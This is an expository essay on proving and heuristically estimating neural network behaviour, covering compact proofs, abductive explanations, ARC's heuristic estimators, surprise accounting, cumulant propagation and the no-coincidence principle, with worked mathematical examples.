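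More careful methods reduced the bound to 5.67 without multiplying out all four matrices. But when the researchers allowed only as many steps as there are weights, the best bound they got was 97. They suspect that there is often no short, readable explanation of why random errors fail to build up across a network's layers, and that this will remain a problem in practice.

For simplicity, suppose that errors add instead of multiplying, and that in our idealised account of a network the right answer leads the runner-up by a margin of 2. The real network differs from the account by a thousand error terms, each between −0.01 and 0.01. If we know only these limits, the proof has to allow for every term reducing the margin by 0.01. The total reduction is then 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, five times the margin, so the proof fails.

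If the signs are independent and each is as likely to be positive as negative, the terms mostly cancel. Each term has a variance of at most 0.01² = 0.0001. The variances of independent terms add, so the sum has a variance of at most 0.1 and a standard deviation of at most √0.1, or about 0.32. The margin is more than six standard deviations. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for sums of this kind, the chance that the errors add up to the whole margin is at most e⁻²⁰, or about one in 500 million. The network is almost certainly right, but we cannot prove it from the limits on the terms alone.

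This calculation is a proof about random signs, but the network's weights are fixed numbers. To apply it to the network, we would first have to prove that the error terms behave independently as the input varies, and the only general way to do that may be to go through the inputs one by one.

The proof is conservative for good reason. If every pair of error terms has a correlation of just 0.01, the variance of the sum rises from 0.1 to about 1.1, and the standard deviation rises to about 1.05. The margin is then less than two standard deviations, and the network could be wrong on a few per cent of inputs. Anyone who sampled the whole sum would soon notice this. Someone who inspected the terms two at a time probably wouldn't, because it takes tens of thousands of samples to detect a correlation of 0.01, and there are 499,500 pairs. So a thousand errors are harmless only if they are very nearly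 unrelated, which is hard to prove.

ARC, which funded the project by Gross and colleagues, concludes that provable guarantees are unworkable as a long-term goal for large networks. It sees the same difficulty in other fields. A good cryptographic hash function scrambles its input until the output looks random, and a gas spreads evenly through a room, but in both cases a proof that no hidden pattern interferes seems out of reach. ARC therefore prefers heuristic arguments, which presume independence by default. Gabriel Wu, a visiting researcher at ARC, produced one for the Max-of-K networks. It roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of assuming their worst case. The resulting estimate is much closer to the true accuracy than the proof's bound, but it is not guaranteed.

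### Structure that looked like noise

One can look for more structure before giving up on proofs. An error is structureless only relative to what people have understood so far, and later work has found structure in some seemingly patternless weights that a proof can use.

In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied small transformers that add two numbers on a clock with 59 hours, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. Earlier researchers had found that such networks represent numbers as angles. They knew what the MLP layer does with the angles, because they had run it on all possible inputs, but they couldn't say how 512 neurons with irregular weights do it.

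Yip and colleagues found that each neuron has its own angle φ in its input weights and almost exactly the angle 2φ in its output weights. Let s be the angle that represents the sum of the two inputs and t the angle that represents a candidate answer. The neurons together then approximate the integral

∫ ReLU[cos(s/2 + φ)] · cos(t + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(s − t),

taken over a full circle of angles φ. ReLU is the simple curve that each neuron applies, which replaces negative numbers by zero. The right-hand side is largest when t equals s, which means that the right answer gets the highest score. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to the area under the curve, just as in the approximations students draw when they first learn about integrals.

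The angles are still random. In the network the researchers describe in most detail, the gaps between neighbouring angles average 0.054, with a standard deviation of 0.049, which is about what randomly scattered points would give. But this randomness no longer matters much, because the error of a rectangle depends on its width, and a verifier can measure every width without running the network on any input. If the angles are evenly spaced, the worst-case error even shrinks as the number of neurons grows, whereas in the example of the thousand terms, each additional term made the worst case worse. Yip and colleagues obtained useful bounds on the MLP's output in a number of steps proportional to the number of weights, and they report that their interpretation also holds for another 150 transformers.

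A study of a related task had more mixed results. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, and doing one rearrangement after another always gives one of the same 120. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 networks to take two rearrangements and output the combined one. All 100 networks were correct on all 14,400 possible pairs.

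Their verifier builds an idealised copy of the network that follows the explanation exactly. For each pair, it calculates how far the right answer leads in the copy and the most the real network can differ from the copy. If the lead is greater than this maximum difference, the real network must be right on that pair. According to the explanation, the neurons are organised around small sets of vectors that a rearrangement shuffles among themselves. This makes the copy so symmetrical that running it on one pair gives the lead for every pair.

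The verifier took an average of 0.75 seconds, against 2.2 for brute force. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks but 0% for about half, although those networks make no mistakes either. When Wu and colleagues inspected the failures, they found that many of the networks depart from the explanation in specific ways. For instance, some lack part of the set of neurons that the symmetry requires. The researchers speculate that these networks approximate the missing sum by numerical integration, as the clock networks do. If so, what looked like random error has a reason that hasn't been discovered yet.

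Wu and colleagues found good evidence that proofs can expose gaps that other tests miss. An earlier team had explained the same kind of network differently and supported its account with causal interventions. When Wu and colleagues turned that account into a verifier, it could not guarantee accuracy above 0% for any network. They then repeated the interventions on a network for which the earlier account cannot be right, and the results still supported it.

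A guarantee of 0% is weaker evidence than it sounds, however, because we can't tell from a useless bound alone whether the explanation is wrong or incomplete, its translation into a proof is clumsy, or the remaining error has no structure. The earlier account, for example, describes the individual neurons correctly but leaves too much unspecified, and a cleverer translation might have yielded a better bound.

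### Larger networks and smaller claims

All of these networks have a single layer and an exactly defined task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) says the main obstacle to going further is the difficulty of writing the proofs, which researchers have so far done by hand. It proposes deriving them from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder whose features are shared across several layers. This could automate much of the work, but a proof would still have to bound the crosscoder's reconstruction error. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that compact proofs and provable methods of finding circuits still work only on small models.

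Other researchers still demand certainty but try to prove less. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) looks for a circuit inside an image-recognition network that provably agrees with the whole network throughout a continuous region of inputs. Such a region might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel. Its method can also prove that the circuit has no unnecessary parts, in several senses of "unnecessary". In tests on various vision models, its circuits had much stronger guarantees than those found by standard methods, which check agreement only at individual inputs.

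*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for statements about attention in transformers. If a researcher observes on one prompt that a head attends mostly to certain tokens, the method can certify that this remains true when the input varies within fixed limits.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) instead proposes designing or modifying networks so that claims about their circuits are easier to check. It uses a solver, a program that either proves a logical statement or finds a counterexample. The solver can check, for example, whether a short symbolic rule describes a circuit exactly on every input in a declared domain. The paper explicitly does not aim to verify arbitrary language models.

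Restricting a proof to a small region of inputs helps because the error terms vary less there, so their worst case is less extreme. But the guarantee holds only within that region. Proving that a network classifies all slight variations of one photograph the same way doesn't establish how often it is right on photographs in general, let alone on unusual ones.

*BlockCert* (2025) divides the network instead of the inputs. It replaces each block of a transformer with a simpler substitute and issues a certificate recording the substitute's error and how much of a given set of prompts it covers. A statement about the whole transformer still requires combining the errors of all the blocks, and if nobody knows how those errors are related, the worst-case error again accumulates across blocks.

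### Proofs about a single prediction

Researchers in a separate tradition of computer science prove why a model made one particular prediction. The regularities that cause problems for their proofs are in the data rather than the weights.

Suppose a model receives a list of features v and predicts the class c. An abductive explanation is a set of features S that guarantees this prediction:

for every possible input x, if xᵢ = vᵢ for all features i in S, then the model predicts c for x.

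The set must also be minimal, meaning the guarantee fails if we remove any feature. A solver can find such sets for models that we can write as logical formulas, including decision lists, boosted trees and some simplified neural networks.

Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, give an example from census data, where a model predicts whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year. The model predicts that a person with these features does:

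- education: high school
- marital status: married
- occupation: sales
- relationship: husband
- sex: male
- weekly hours: 40 to 45

The only abductive explanation consists of education, marital status, occupation and relationship. With those four fixed, the prediction stays the same whatever the person's sex and working hours.

The solver has to include marital status, even though a husband is always married, because "every possible input" covers every combination of values, including a husband who has never married. The model's prediction is different for this impossible person, so the guarantee would fail without the feature. Similarly, the proof about the thousand error terms had to allow for an alignment of signs that practically never happens. Both proofs are correct, but they are weaker or longer than necessary because they cover cases that don't arise.

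The remedy is to tell the solver about the regularity. Yu and colleagues follow a proposal by Gorji and Rubin from the same year, who argued that constraints on which combinations can occur lead to better explanations. The guarantee then becomes:

for every possible input x *that obeys the rules*, if xᵢ = vᵢ for all features i in S, then the model predicts c for x.

With the rule "if the relationship is husband, then the marital status is married", the three features education, occupation and relationship are enough to explain the prediction. The rule also improves explanations of what would have changed the prediction. Without it, one correct answer is "a different marital status alone", but this describes an unmarried husband. Yu and colleagues prove that background knowledge improves both kinds of explanation in general.

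However, Yu and colleagues take the rules from the data. They assume the dataset is trustworthy, and their program searches it for short if-then rules that hold without exception. The proof is as rigorous as before, but it now has a premise that rests on observation.

How much this matters depends on the rule. In the six rows that Yu and colleagues print as an illustration, every husband is married, and so is everyone who works in sales. Both rules hold without exception, and either would let the solver drop marital status from the explanation. The first is true more or less by definition, but the second is a coincidence among two people, and a guarantee that relies on it would fail for an unmarried salesperson. A larger dataset would eliminate the sales rule, but it could still contain others that hold only in the place and period it comes from. The solver can't distinguish such rules from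 ones that hold generally, because the data contain no exceptions to either.

Suppose a classifier labels a text as American politics if it contains both "Barack" and "Obama". An abductive explanation of this label has to include both words. If we add the rule that "Obama" always accompanies "Barack", the explanation shrinks to "Barack", but it fails on texts that mention another Barack without the word "Obama".

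Yu and colleagues therefore also report which rules each explanation used, so that a person can check them. This works well when the rules are few and readable, such as the one about husbands. For a large language model, the list would include much of what people regularly write about the world. Error terms inside a network are different because whether they cancel is a computational fact that can be settled without any rule about the data. One could still measure on a sample that they cancel and add this to a proof as a premise, but the result would then be only as reliable as the sample.

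## How does a heuristic argument account for a pattern it cannot prove?

A proof that a thousand errors of size 0.01 cancel has to rule out every way they might add up. A heuristic argument assumes that the errors are unrelated until someone finds a relation, so it can immediately give an estimate of about 0.3 for their sum, rather than 10. The estimate may have to change if someone later finds a relation.

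### Counting twin primes

Mathematicians often use heuristic arguments for questions they cannot settle. Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many such pairs, but *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) shows how to estimate the number below a large number N.

Of the numbers up to N, roughly one in ln N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. If we don't know how "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are related, we can treat them as independent and multiply their probabilities, which gives 1/(ln N)². We then expect about N/(ln N)² pairs below N. This number grows without limit, so there should be infinitely many pairs. The paper calls the default behind this step the presumption of independence. For any two quantities X and Y, it estimates the average of their product as

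E[XY] ≈ E[X] · E[Y],

unless we know something about how X and Y are related.

Such an estimate can be wrong by chance. The formula predicts about one pair of twin primes between 10,000 and 10,100, but there are four, starting with 10,007 and 10,009. That many is a bit unlikely, but not unlikely enough to suggest a hidden rule.

A heuristic argument can also be wrong because we have overlooked a relation. One of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only primes of the form x and x + 1. Yet the same reasoning assigns a probability of 1 to there being infinitely many such pairs. Christiano and colleagues therefore stress that the probabilities in a heuristic argument express only the uncertainty from chance, not the risk that someone will later point out a relation we missed.

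Twin primes are also related, but less drastically, and we can correct the estimate for one small prime at a time:

- Two independent numbers are both odd with probability 1/4. But x and x + 2 are both odd with probability 1/2, so we multiply the estimate by 2.
- Two independent numbers both avoid being multiples of 3 with probability 4/9. For x and x + 2 the probability is only 1/3, so we multiply by 3/4.
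- For multiples of 5, the probabilities are 16/25 and 3/5, so we multiply by 15/16.

The later factors approach 1, and the product settles at about 1.32. The corrected estimate, 1.32 · N/(ln N)², seems to agree with actual counts but remains unproven.

If we stop after the first correction, the estimate is 2 · N/(ln N)², which is further from the apparent truth than the original estimate. A valid argument can therefore make an estimate worse, and Christiano and colleagues expect this to happen with any estimator, however good. So someone could mislead us by choosing which true relations to mention. ARC hopes to reach reliable conclusions by searching thoroughly for structure, but we can't tell from the estimate itself when the search has been thorough enough.

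The method is widely applicable. Christiano and colleagues looked at a random sample from Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory and guessed that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than three quarters of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, since they were judging their own arguments. Assuming independence by default also works for physical systems. Suppose we place 15 billiard balls on the left half of a frictionless table and send them off in random directions. Tracking every collision is impractical, but if we treat the balls as independent, we can estimate that each is almost equally likely to be on either side after twenty seconds.

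### Can a program judge such arguments?

A program can check a formal proof. It takes a statement and a supposed proof, and returns whether the statement is true, false, or not settled by the proof. Christiano and colleagues would like a similar program, called a heuristic estimator, for heuristic arguments. It takes a precisely defined quantity Y and a set of arguments Π, and returns a best guess, G(Y | Π). Unlike a proof checker, it always returns a number, even if Π is empty. It doesn't have to find the arguments itself.

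It is surprisingly hard to say how G should work. A simple rule, guessing the midpoint between the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound proved for Y, can give inconsistent estimates. Suppose A and B are each either 0 or 1, but their definitions are so complicated that we can prove nothing else about them. We then know only that the product AB is between 0 and 1, so the guess is 1/2. The guess is also 1/2 for A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). But exactly one of these four products is 1 and the others are 0, so the guesses should add up to 1, not 2. The presumption of independence gives 1/4 for each, which is consistent.

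Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have, but they knew of no estimator with all six. For example, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates of the terms, it should never contradict a proof it has received, and irrelevant arguments should not change its estimates.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) proposed a further requirement in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Let Y be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on through √120. Before calculating any digits, we can only estimate each as 4.5, for a total of 90. If we then learn that the first digit is 5, the estimate becomes 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. The second digit is 4, which brings the estimate back to 90. After all twenty digits, it is 78, the exact answer.

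The estimate changes at every step, but nobody could have said in advance in which direction. If we had expected the next digit to raise the estimate, we should have raised it already. Formally, if Π′ is a part of the arguments in Π, the requirement is

G( G(Y | Π) | Π′ ) = G(Y | Π′).

In words, the estimator's guess about what it would say after reading more arguments should be what it says now.

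This requirement does not single out good estimators, because a bad one can meet it by treating questions about its own later estimates as a special case and repeating its current answer. The paper therefore also tried a version based on actual errors, which requires that, over a known collection of problems, the errors average zero and are uncorrelated with certain simple predictors.

That version was too demanding. For one basic problem, estimating the average product of several related quantities that each follow a bell curve, the researchers proved that computing an accurate estimator of a simple linear kind is #P-hard. It is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to an arbitrary logical puzzle, which nobody expects to be feasible for large cases. Approximately accurate estimates are feasible under some assumptions, but the general question remained open. So people can recognise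 a good heuristic argument about primes, but there is still no general rule that would let a program do the same.

Some doubt that there is anything to formalise. One mathematician who had spent about three months at ARC thought the agenda confused logic, the study of which statements follow from others, with statistics, the study of populations of random objects. On this view, simple random models often work in number theory, but this is a convenient fact about number theory rather than the first sign of a theory that unites the two subjects.

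He later withdrew the broadest form of this criticism. Suppose a circuit outputs zero far more often than circuits of its size normally do. One part may output zero because of a theorem, while another scrambles its input so thoroughly that we can only treat the result as random. A complete explanation then needs a proof for the first part and a statistical model for the second. He still expects any fully general theory to fail, because some true statements have no proof and because cryptography can hide the reason for a circuit's behaviour. I find the revised view persuasive. It suggests judging heuristic arguments by how well they work on particular kinds of network, rather than waiting for a universal estimator.

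### Updating only on what one has checked

Learning that the sixth digit of √101 is 5 did not change our guess of 4.5 for the sixth digit of √102. Under ARC's rule for mechanistic estimates, each observation likewise replaces the default estimate only for the input observed. So observing an output of 1 on 100 of a network's 2ⁿ possible inputs raises the estimated average output only from 0 to 100/2ⁿ.

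The rule seems inflexible in that example, but ARC's Michael Winer gives another in which it does better than sampling. The Liouville function λ(i) is +1 if i has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Repeated factors count separately, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three prime factors and λ(12) = −1. We want the average of λ over all numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion.

Suppose we check 1,000 of these numbers at random and find 485 with an even number of factors and 515 with an odd number, so the values add up to −30. A sampler divides by 1,000 and estimates the average as −0.03. The mechanistic estimate assumes by default that +1 and −1 are equally common and that the values are unrelated, so it divides −30 by 2³⁰, which gives about −0.00000003.

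If the defaults are right, the true average is similar to that of a billion coin tosses, which typically differs from zero by 1/√2³⁰, or about 0.00003. The sampler's error is therefore likely to be about a thousand times that of someone who guessed zero without checking anything. To match that guess, the sampler would have to check roughly as many numbers as there are in total.

A heuristic argument relies on default assumptions, such as treating the values of λ as independent. Mathematicians have proved that λ averages to zero in the long run, but not that its values behave as if they were independent. According to ARC, if the values turned out to be related, a further heuristic argument would explain how, and the estimator could use it. Winer also points out that a mechanistic estimator may pick at random which cases to check, as long as it doesn't assume that the unchecked cases resemble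 them.

The potential gain is largest for rare events. ARC imagines a detector that reports a catastrophe only if three conditions are all true of a model's output. If each holds once in a million inputs and we know they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. We can estimate the three separate probabilities with about three million samples, whereas observing the combination directly would take about 10¹⁸. But overlooking a relation can also cause the largest errors for rare events. If the three conditions have a common cause, the true probability could be as high as one in a million, and presuming independence would understate the risk by a factor of a trillion.

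### Counting surprise in bits

Since almost any pattern could be a coincidence, we need some measure of how much an explanation explains. ARC proposes surprise accounting. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a coin landing on heads has a surprise of 1 bit, and ten heads in a row have a surprise of 10. The method adds two amounts:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

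We can judge an explanation by adding two amounts. The first is the number of details in the explanation that could just as well have been different. The second is how unlikely the pattern still is once we accept the explanation. A good explanation has a low total.

ARC's example is a small circuit with eight inputs, each either TRUE or FALSE. The top and bottom halves of the circuit both read all eight inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The gates look random, but the circuit outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs. These are the bit counts for four attempts to explain why, each building on the one before:

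| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The AND and OR gates follow a pattern | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, we treat each output as a fair coin toss, so 256 outputs that are all TRUE have a surprise of 256 bits.

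An OR gate outputs TRUE unless both of its inputs are FALSE, so by default we expect TRUE three quarters of the time. Each TRUE then has a surprise of only log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits, and 256 of them add up to 106.25 bits. The explanation takes 1 bit to specify, because the final gate could equally have been an AND.

Next, we compare the NOT gates, which turn TRUE into FALSE and vice versa. There are 15 pairs of corresponding connections in the two halves. In the eight pairs closest to the inputs, exactly one connection of each pair has a NOT gate. In the other seven, either both have one or neither does. Specifying this regularity takes 15 bits, one for each pair. It makes the halves disagree slightly more often than they would by chance, with a correlation of −1/8 between their results. The probability that both are FALSE falls from 0.25 to about 0.22. This saves 15.08 bits, barely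 more than the 15 used to specify the regularity.

In the last pattern, the bottom half has an OR gate wherever the top half has an AND gate, and vice versa. Describing this for the seven pairs of gates adds another 7 bits to the explanation. Together with the pattern of NOT gates, it implies that the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half. One of the two must therefore be TRUE, so the final OR gate always outputs TRUE. The explanation is now a proof, so no surprise remains.

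The steps also show a difficulty in automating the search. The pattern of NOT gates barely lowers the total, but without it the pattern of AND and OR gates would not give a proof. A program that kept only discoveries that immediately lowered the total by a useful amount might have stopped at 107.25 bits.

To decide when to stop looking for a better explanation, ARC suggests comparing the total surprise with how much selection went into producing the pattern. If the two are equal, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. Here we know how much selection there was, because the circuit's designer chose the top half at random and built the bottom half as its negation. The comparison is much harder for a trained network, because we would have to know how strongly training selected for the pattern.

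The counts also depend on which possibilities we treat as equally likely beforehand. Counting the OR gate as 1 bit assumes that AND gates are just as common. This assumption hardly matters when we compare 23 bits with 256, but I wouldn't draw any conclusion from the difference between 107.25 and 107.17.

### A thousand random labels

Suppose someone labels each of 1,000 pictures "yes" or "no" by tossing a coin, then trains a network until its answer matches the label for every picture. Why do all of its answers match?

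With no explanation, each match has a surprise of 1 bit, so the total is 1,000 bits. We could explain the matches by listing the labels the network has stored ("yes" for the first picture, "no" for the second, and so on). This removes all the surprise, but the list itself takes 1,000 bits, so the total is unchanged. If we list only the first 400 labels, the list takes 400 bits and the other 600 matches still have a surprise of 1 bit each. The total is 1,000 bits however many labels we list.

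If a rule produces the labels, such as "yes" for every picture with an even number and "no" for the rest, stating the rule might take 20 bits. No surprise remains, so the total falls from 1,000 bits to 20. In an intermediate case, 900 of the labels are "yes" in no particular order. Stating this number takes about 10 bits, and each label then has an average surprise of about 0.47 bits, so the total is roughly 480 bits. This explanation accounts for the imbalance but not for which pictures are the exceptions.

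ARC considers a lookup table a good enough explanation for memorised facts if no other explanation has a lower total surprise. This seems right as advice on when to stop looking. But for random labels, the table only ties with having no explanation, so it would be odd to say that we understand the network better after writing it down. Surprise accounting measures how many bits of the memorised facts no shorter explanation will remove, but it doesn't make those facts explainable.

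We know that this number is about 1,000 for the labels because we know about the coin. Someone who saw only the network and the pictures could not be sure, because the labels might follow a complicated rule that takes 300 bits to state. Until somebody found that rule, the lowest known total would still be 1,000.

### Following a distribution through a network

Surprise accounting grades an explanation but doesn't calculate a network's average output. For that, ARC uses cumulant propagation, which Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2022. The algorithm starts with a summary of the whole input distribution and computes how each layer changes it, without running the network on particular inputs.

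The summary consists of cumulants. First-order cumulants are the averages of the activations, and second-order cumulants are their variances and covariances, which measure how much the activations vary and how far they vary together. Third-order cumulants measure, among other things, how lopsided a distribution is, and higher orders describe finer details. For a bell curve, all cumulants above the second order are zero. The algorithm tracks cumulants up to some order K and by default treats the rest as zero, much as we treated x and x + 2 as unrelated until we knew of a connection between them.

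A tiny network can show the steps. It has two inputs, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each input goes to its own neuron, which replaces negative values with zero, giving the activations a₁ and a₂. A third neuron calculates 2a₁ − a₂ and also replaces negative values with zero. We want to find the third neuron's average output.

1. The inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, by definition.
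2. Replacing negative values by zero raises the mean of each activation to about 0.40 and lowers its variance to about 0.34.
3. The mean of 2a₁ − a₂ is 2 × 0.40 − 0.40 = 0.40. Because a₁ and a₂ are independent, the variance is 4 × 0.34 + 0.34 = 1.70.
4. We now treat 2a₁ − a₂ as if it followed a bell curve with this mean and variance. Replacing the negative part of that curve by zero gives an average of 0.74.

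The true average is about 0.65. Only the fourth step is inexact, because a combination of two clipped quantities doesn't follow a bell curve. If we also track the third-order cumulant, the estimate improves to 0.72, and adding the fourth-order cumulant improves it to 0.69.

In a wide network, a neuron adds up hundreds of activations instead of two. The distribution of a sum of many small, roughly unrelated terms is close to a bell curve, so the fourth step introduces much less error. Neurons in a real network share their inputs, so the algorithm has to track covariances too.

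### ARC's results for random networks

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this works. The networks have n neurons in every layer and independent random weights, and their inputs come from a bell curve. The average output across all such networks is zero, so the task is to calculate how far one network's weights move its average from zero.

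A plain version of the algorithm failed because its error stayed about the same however wide the network was. The covariance between two different neurons shrinks as the network gets wider, so approximating it causes little error. But a neuron's variance doesn't shrink, so neither do errors in terms where the same neuron appears more than once. The researchers changed the algorithm to handle these terms more accurately and added a correction for some of the cumulants it would otherwise ignore. With both changes, the squared error fell in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the network's width.

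They proved that, for networks of a fixed depth and a small enough desired error, the best version needs less computation than sampling by a factor of n to reach the same accuracy. The proof assumes that each neuron's fixed curve is a polynomial, but the experiments used the more common curve that replaces negative values with zero. To get nearly exact answers for comparison, the researchers ran about 17 billion random inputs through each network.

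At a width of 256, these were the results for equal amounts of computation:

| Hidden layers | Best versions of cumulant propagation compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | squared error about 1,000 times smaller |
| 4 | squared error about 10 to 100 times smaller |
| 8 | worse than sampling once the algorithm tracks fourth-order cumulants |

Depth is a problem because each layer's approximations feed into the next. According to the theory, the algorithm would overtake sampling again at eight layers if the network were wide enough. Nobody knows whether any mechanistic method can match sampling as the number of layers grows without limit, or when the network is narrow and the required accuracy keeps increasing.

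Cumulant propagation had a greater advantage over sampling for rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last step of the network with a test of whether a value exceeds 3, and estimated how often it does. An event that happens once in 570,000 inputs will usually not appear in 5,695 samples. With the same computation as those samples require, cumulant propagation estimated probabilities of about that size with a typical error below 30%.

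These comparisons count arithmetic operations. ARC acknowledges that the algorithm is often slower than sampling in running time, because nobody has seriously optimised it for hardware. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, which worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

The more important limitation is that these networks are untrained, so they contain no learned structure, only the kind of noise that undermined the short proofs about finding the largest number. The result therefore shows that the presumption of independence can account for such noise very accurately, at least in wide and fairly shallow networks.

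It also shows that we can learn some accidents of a network's weights without sampling its outputs. There is no deeper reason why one random network has an average output of 0.03 and another −0.05, but an algorithm can calculate these averages from the weights without running either network.

In a random network, the low-order cumulants matter most, so the algorithm can shorten the calculation by ignoring the others. Training breaks this assumption because gradient descent can make a few higher-order cumulants important, for example if a neuron responds only to one combination of many activations. At a width of 256, there are about 17 million combinations of three neurons and more than four billion of four, so tracking all of them soon becomes impractical. ARC does not expect cumulant propagation to work even for a network with one hidden layer if its output weights have been trained.

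ARC hopes to give the estimator an explanation that identifies which higher-order cumulants matter, and to update that explanation after every training step. In 2025 it reported substantial progress, but no complete solution, for the network with one hidden layer, whose inputs still come from a bell curve. A language model's inputs are texts, and an estimator that starts from a bell curve has no information about which names occur in them.

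## Can a pattern in a network hold for no reason?

Cumulant propagation works on random networks because they contain hardly any structure that it could miss. A trained network can behave very differently from the method's estimate, and ARC assumes that whenever this happens, there is a reason that somebody could write down. If ARC is wrong, a trained network may contain patterns that are far too regular to be luck but have no explanation.

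### The no-coincidence principle

ARC takes this assumption from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who asked why mathematicians feel sure of statements they can't prove. Most of them believe, for example, that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal digits of π. According to ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), Gowers's answer is that any other share would be an outrageous coincidence, and that such coincidences happen in mathematics only for a reason. Nobody has seen any sign of a reason for one digit to appear more often than another, so each probably does make up a tenth.

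A heuristic argument like the one about twin primes counts as a reason, even without a proof, as long as it makes the coincidence unsurprising.

The no-coincidence principle also differs from induction. Suppose 11% of the first million digits of π were 3s, which would be about 33 standard deviations too many. Induction would lead us to expect the surplus to continue. The principle implies only that the surplus has a reason, which may or may not apply to later digits. If the surplus continued forever for no reason, the inductive prediction would be correct but the principle would be false.

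Chebyshev's bias is one coincidence that has passed this test. Every prime except 2 leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4. Primes with remainder 3 are usually ahead, though one would expect the two kinds to be equally common. Below 100, for example, 13 primes have remainder 3 and 11 have remainder 1. Mathematicians can prove the bias only by assuming strong forms of the unproven Riemann hypothesis, but they have a good heuristic reason for it. Theory predicts a balance when the squares of primes are counted along with the primes, at half weight. The square of an odd prime always has remainder 1, so the primes themselves have to tend towards remainder 3 to compensate.

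The Hadamard conjecture is a harder case. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half their positions. The conjecture is that such tables exist for every size divisible by 4. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but Matolcsi reported in 2025 that he and his colleagues at ARC had found no simple argument for it.

The presumption of independence even leads to the wrong prediction here. Two random rows of length 20 agree in exactly half of their places with a probability of about 0.18, and a table of size 20 has 190 pairs of rows. Treating the pairs as independent, we would expect about 10⁻²³ Hadamard matrices among the 2⁴⁰⁰ possible tables. Yet mathematicians have constructed Hadamard matrices of size 20. For sizes like this one, the construction is a reason, but a reason for the whole conjecture would have to cover every multiple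 of 4. ARC is therefore committed to the view that either the conjecture is false or it is true for a simple reason that everyone has missed. Matolcsi calls this an awkward basis for an alignment agenda.

ARC assumes that the reason for a surprising fact is not much longer than a statement of the fact. Matolcsi also doubts whether this holds for some proven theorems. For example, the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … equals π²/6, which takes one line to write down, but he isn't convinced that its simplest explanation is similarly short. This is hard to settle without a formal language in which to measure the length of explanations.

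### A version for circuits

People can argue about an informal principle indefinitely, so ARC formulated a version precise enough for a counterexample to refute. ARC researcher Eric Neyman presented it in 2025. It concerns reversible circuits, which never turn two different inputs into the same output and so only rearrange the possible strings of bits.

Let C be a reversible circuit that reads 3n bits and outputs 3n bits. C has property P if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that ends in n zeros.

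If n is 10, the circuit works on strings of 30 bits, and about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If C rearranges the strings as if at random, each of these inputs has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. We should therefore expect about 1,024 of them to do so, and the probability that none do is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Yet some circuits do have property P. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has it for an obvious reason, since it turns the ten zeros into ten ones.

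The conjecture is that there is a program V, called a verifier, that reads a circuit C and a string of advice π, and meets two conditions:

- For every circuit C with property P, some π makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

V's running time and the length of the advice π can grow no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size. The advice serves as the reason for the outrageous property. The first condition means that every circuit with this property has a reason that isn't too long, and the second prevents V from accepting every circuit.

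If the conjecture used 100% instead of 99%, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP. This would mean, roughly, that whenever a puzzle's solutions are easy to check, there is also a short, easily checked proof that the puzzle has no solution when it has none. Most experts, including ARC, think this is false. With 99%, V only has to recognise structure that could plausibly lead to property P, which is easier than establishing that a circuit has P.

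Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n. Only 2ⁿ cases then matter, each with a 2⁻ⁿ chance of violating P, so the circuit has P with a probability of about 1/e, or 37%. V has to accept every circuit of this kind that has P, and since it can't easily tell these from the ones that lack P, it will accept those too. The untouched bits explain why P is no longer an outrageous coincidence for these circuits, but whether a particular circuit has P is still luck.

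ARC first considered circuits that output 1 on every input. It dropped this version partly because V could run the circuit on a few random inputs and accept if the output was always 1. V would then need no advice, and the conjecture would have nothing to do with reasons.

### Evidence for the conjecture

The calculation above assumes that random reversible circuits behave like random rearrangements, which is unproven. Canetti, Chamon and colleagues use a related assumption in cryptography to hide how programs work, and they base it on another conjecture by Gowers.

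Neyman reports that ARC experimented with small circuits drawn at random from those with property P. The structure responsible for the property was obvious, but nobody knows whether this is also true of large circuits.

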